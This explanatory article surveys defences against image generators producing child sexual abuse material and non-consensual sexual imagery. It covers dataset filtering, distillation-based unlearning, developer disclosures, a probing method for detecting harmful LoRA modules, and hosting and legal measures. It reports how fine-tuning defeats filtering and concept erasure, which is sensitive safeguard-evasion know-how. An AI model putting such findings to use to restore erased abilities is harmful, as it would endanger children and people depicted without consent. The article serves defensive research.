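A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture shows the two together. Removing only pictures of a forbidden combination is therefore not enough to prevent a model from generating it. This is why child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

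In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting pictures of children. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would miss millions of pictures of children.

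They then trained models on filtered data and tested them with a harmless stand-in, children wearing glasses. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but 12 attempts were still enough for a 95% chance of success. If a share $r$ of images shows the concept, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

A model that draws a golf ball in only one image out of five has a 95% chance of producing one within 14 attempts. Fine-tuning removed almost all of the extra effort that filtering had imposed. Filtering also affected harmless subjects. On one of the two datasets, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them.

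Even perfect filtering does not stop someone from teaching the model a new concept. Creţu and colleagues showed this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out. They could not produce the character with prompts alone, but after they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 out of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, so the model had learned the character and combined it with something it already knew.

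Filtering has held up much better in language models, as O'Brien and colleagues found with hazardous biology. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers of language models can also use the filtered-out text to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject. But filtering protects only future models, and *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that many older, unfiltered ones are still easy to get.

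### Distillation into fresh weights

Filtering requires the developer to choose the forbidden concepts before training and to check the whole dataset for them. Distillation is a compromise in which the developer trains a new student network to imitate a model from which the concepts have been erased.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows why the student's starting weights matter. The researchers trained two networks to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. One network started with the weights of a language model that knew English and Korean, and the other started with random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the model without Korean, but the one that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster.

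Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the erased weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{erased}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. The student starts as a copy of the erased model when $\alpha = 0$ and keeps nothing of it when $\alpha = 1$. Distillation then repairs the useful abilities. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as training on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. If the same compute ratio held for Stable Diffusion, the method would take at least 90,000 GPU-hours.

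This evidence comes from language models, most of it from small ones. Developers of image generators already use distillation to make their models faster, but their students often start from the teacher's weights. Judging by the experiment with Korean, such a student could keep much of what it is supposed to forget, so distilling for speed may not give the same protection. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that suppresses a class of pictures while distilling a small image generator into a faster one, and its student can also start from the teacher's weights. An earlier method, *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024), also combines the two tasks.

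Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an erasure may not carry over to the fast student model. They instead erase concepts from the student after distillation. This erasure takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card but gives up any benefit that fresh weights might offer.

A proper test would be to erase golf balls from an image generator, distil the erased model into a randomly initialised student, and compare how fast the two models relearn to generate golf balls. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

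### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues also searched the technical reports and licences of ten open video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They were looking for measures against fake sexual content showing real people, and they wrote to the developers for more information. Erasure methods for image generators also apply to these video models.

Only one technical report mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, in a single sentence. The developers of a second model said by email that they had also filtered their training data. Two developers said they had tested for sexual content, one of them by email. Five licences prohibited making such content without consent. No developers reported unlearning, protection against tampering, a staged release or testing a model after fine-tuning.

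Some may have run such tests without publishing them, and the search covered only documents in English. But without results from fine-tuning tests, outsiders can't judge how well an open model's safeguards would hold.

### Testing without generating images

In the United States and several other jurisdictions, even attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal, whatever the purpose. Developers therefore cannot run the usual test of fine-tuning a model and counting the forbidden images it produces, as researchers do with golf balls. Creţu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in for this reason, and they acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ for the real material.

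Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, address one part of this problem, which is to tell whether someone has trained a LoRA module on a harmful category of pictures. Their method, Gaussian probing, attaches the module to its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. It records the activity of some inner layers as the network removes noise, but never turns the result into a picture. If $H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$ is the activity at step $t$ for noise sample $\nu_j$, the simplest version averages over $m$ samples and $T$ steps:

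$$\Phi = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$$

The average $\Phi$ summarises how the module changes the model. A simple classifier then learns to use this average to tell known harmful modules from harmless ones.

A classifier could also take the module's weights directly as input, but it may pick up irrelevant differences. On Civitai, for instance, modules for adult content tend to have larger weights than others. When the researchers rescaled the weights to remove this difference, the direct classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen adult module above a randomly chosen harmless one.

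For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to modules that offenders had specialised for child sexual abuse material: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The researchers did not handle the underlying images. Gaussian probing identified all of these modules. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless modules for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.

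These samples are small. A method that misses 15% of harmful modules would have about a 5% chance of finding all 18. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results do not establish near-perfect detection in practice. False alarms would also be a problem on a large site. If a site screened 100,000 modules for FLUX and 100 were harmful, an error rate of 4.21% would produce about 4,200 false alarms, so roughly 98% of the flagged modules would be harmless. Reviewers could not generate images to determine which flagged modules were harmful.

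The method also covers only modules whose training data came from the harmful category. It was not designed to assess a complete model or to detect harm that arises when users combine several modules. It also wasn't designed to detect resurgence, so a developer can't use it to find out whether an erased concept will return after harmless fine-tuning.

### Hosts, services and the law

A site that hosts models can use this kind of screening to stop people from sharing harmful modules. Screening can't stop an adversary from training a module on her own computer, but it can make the module harder for others to find. One host's ban is much weaker, though, if other hosts are slow to enforce theirs. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then uploaded more than 5,000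 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another large host. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that partial controls are still worthwhile. They cite research on piracy which found that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because abusive images, unlike pirated films, have no legal substitute. But many people who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the tools are hard to find.

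Companies that run a generator or a fine-tuning service have more control over their customers than hosts do, as long as they keep the weights private. Civitai, for example, applies a form of concept erasure in its online generator, where users can't fine-tune it away. A developer can also offer fine-tuning as a service before releasing the weights, and fix the weaknesses that customers expose. But keeping the weights private is not enough by itself. In January 2026, users of xAI's closed system, Grok, were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

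Laws can apply to people whom these companies can't control. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the distribution of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It applies however someone made the image, but only once they share it. Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology that someone used to make deepfakes, if the company did not have "reasonable safeguards" against this. That wording leaves open whether erasure is a reasonable safeguard if someone can undo it with a few minutes of fine-tuning.
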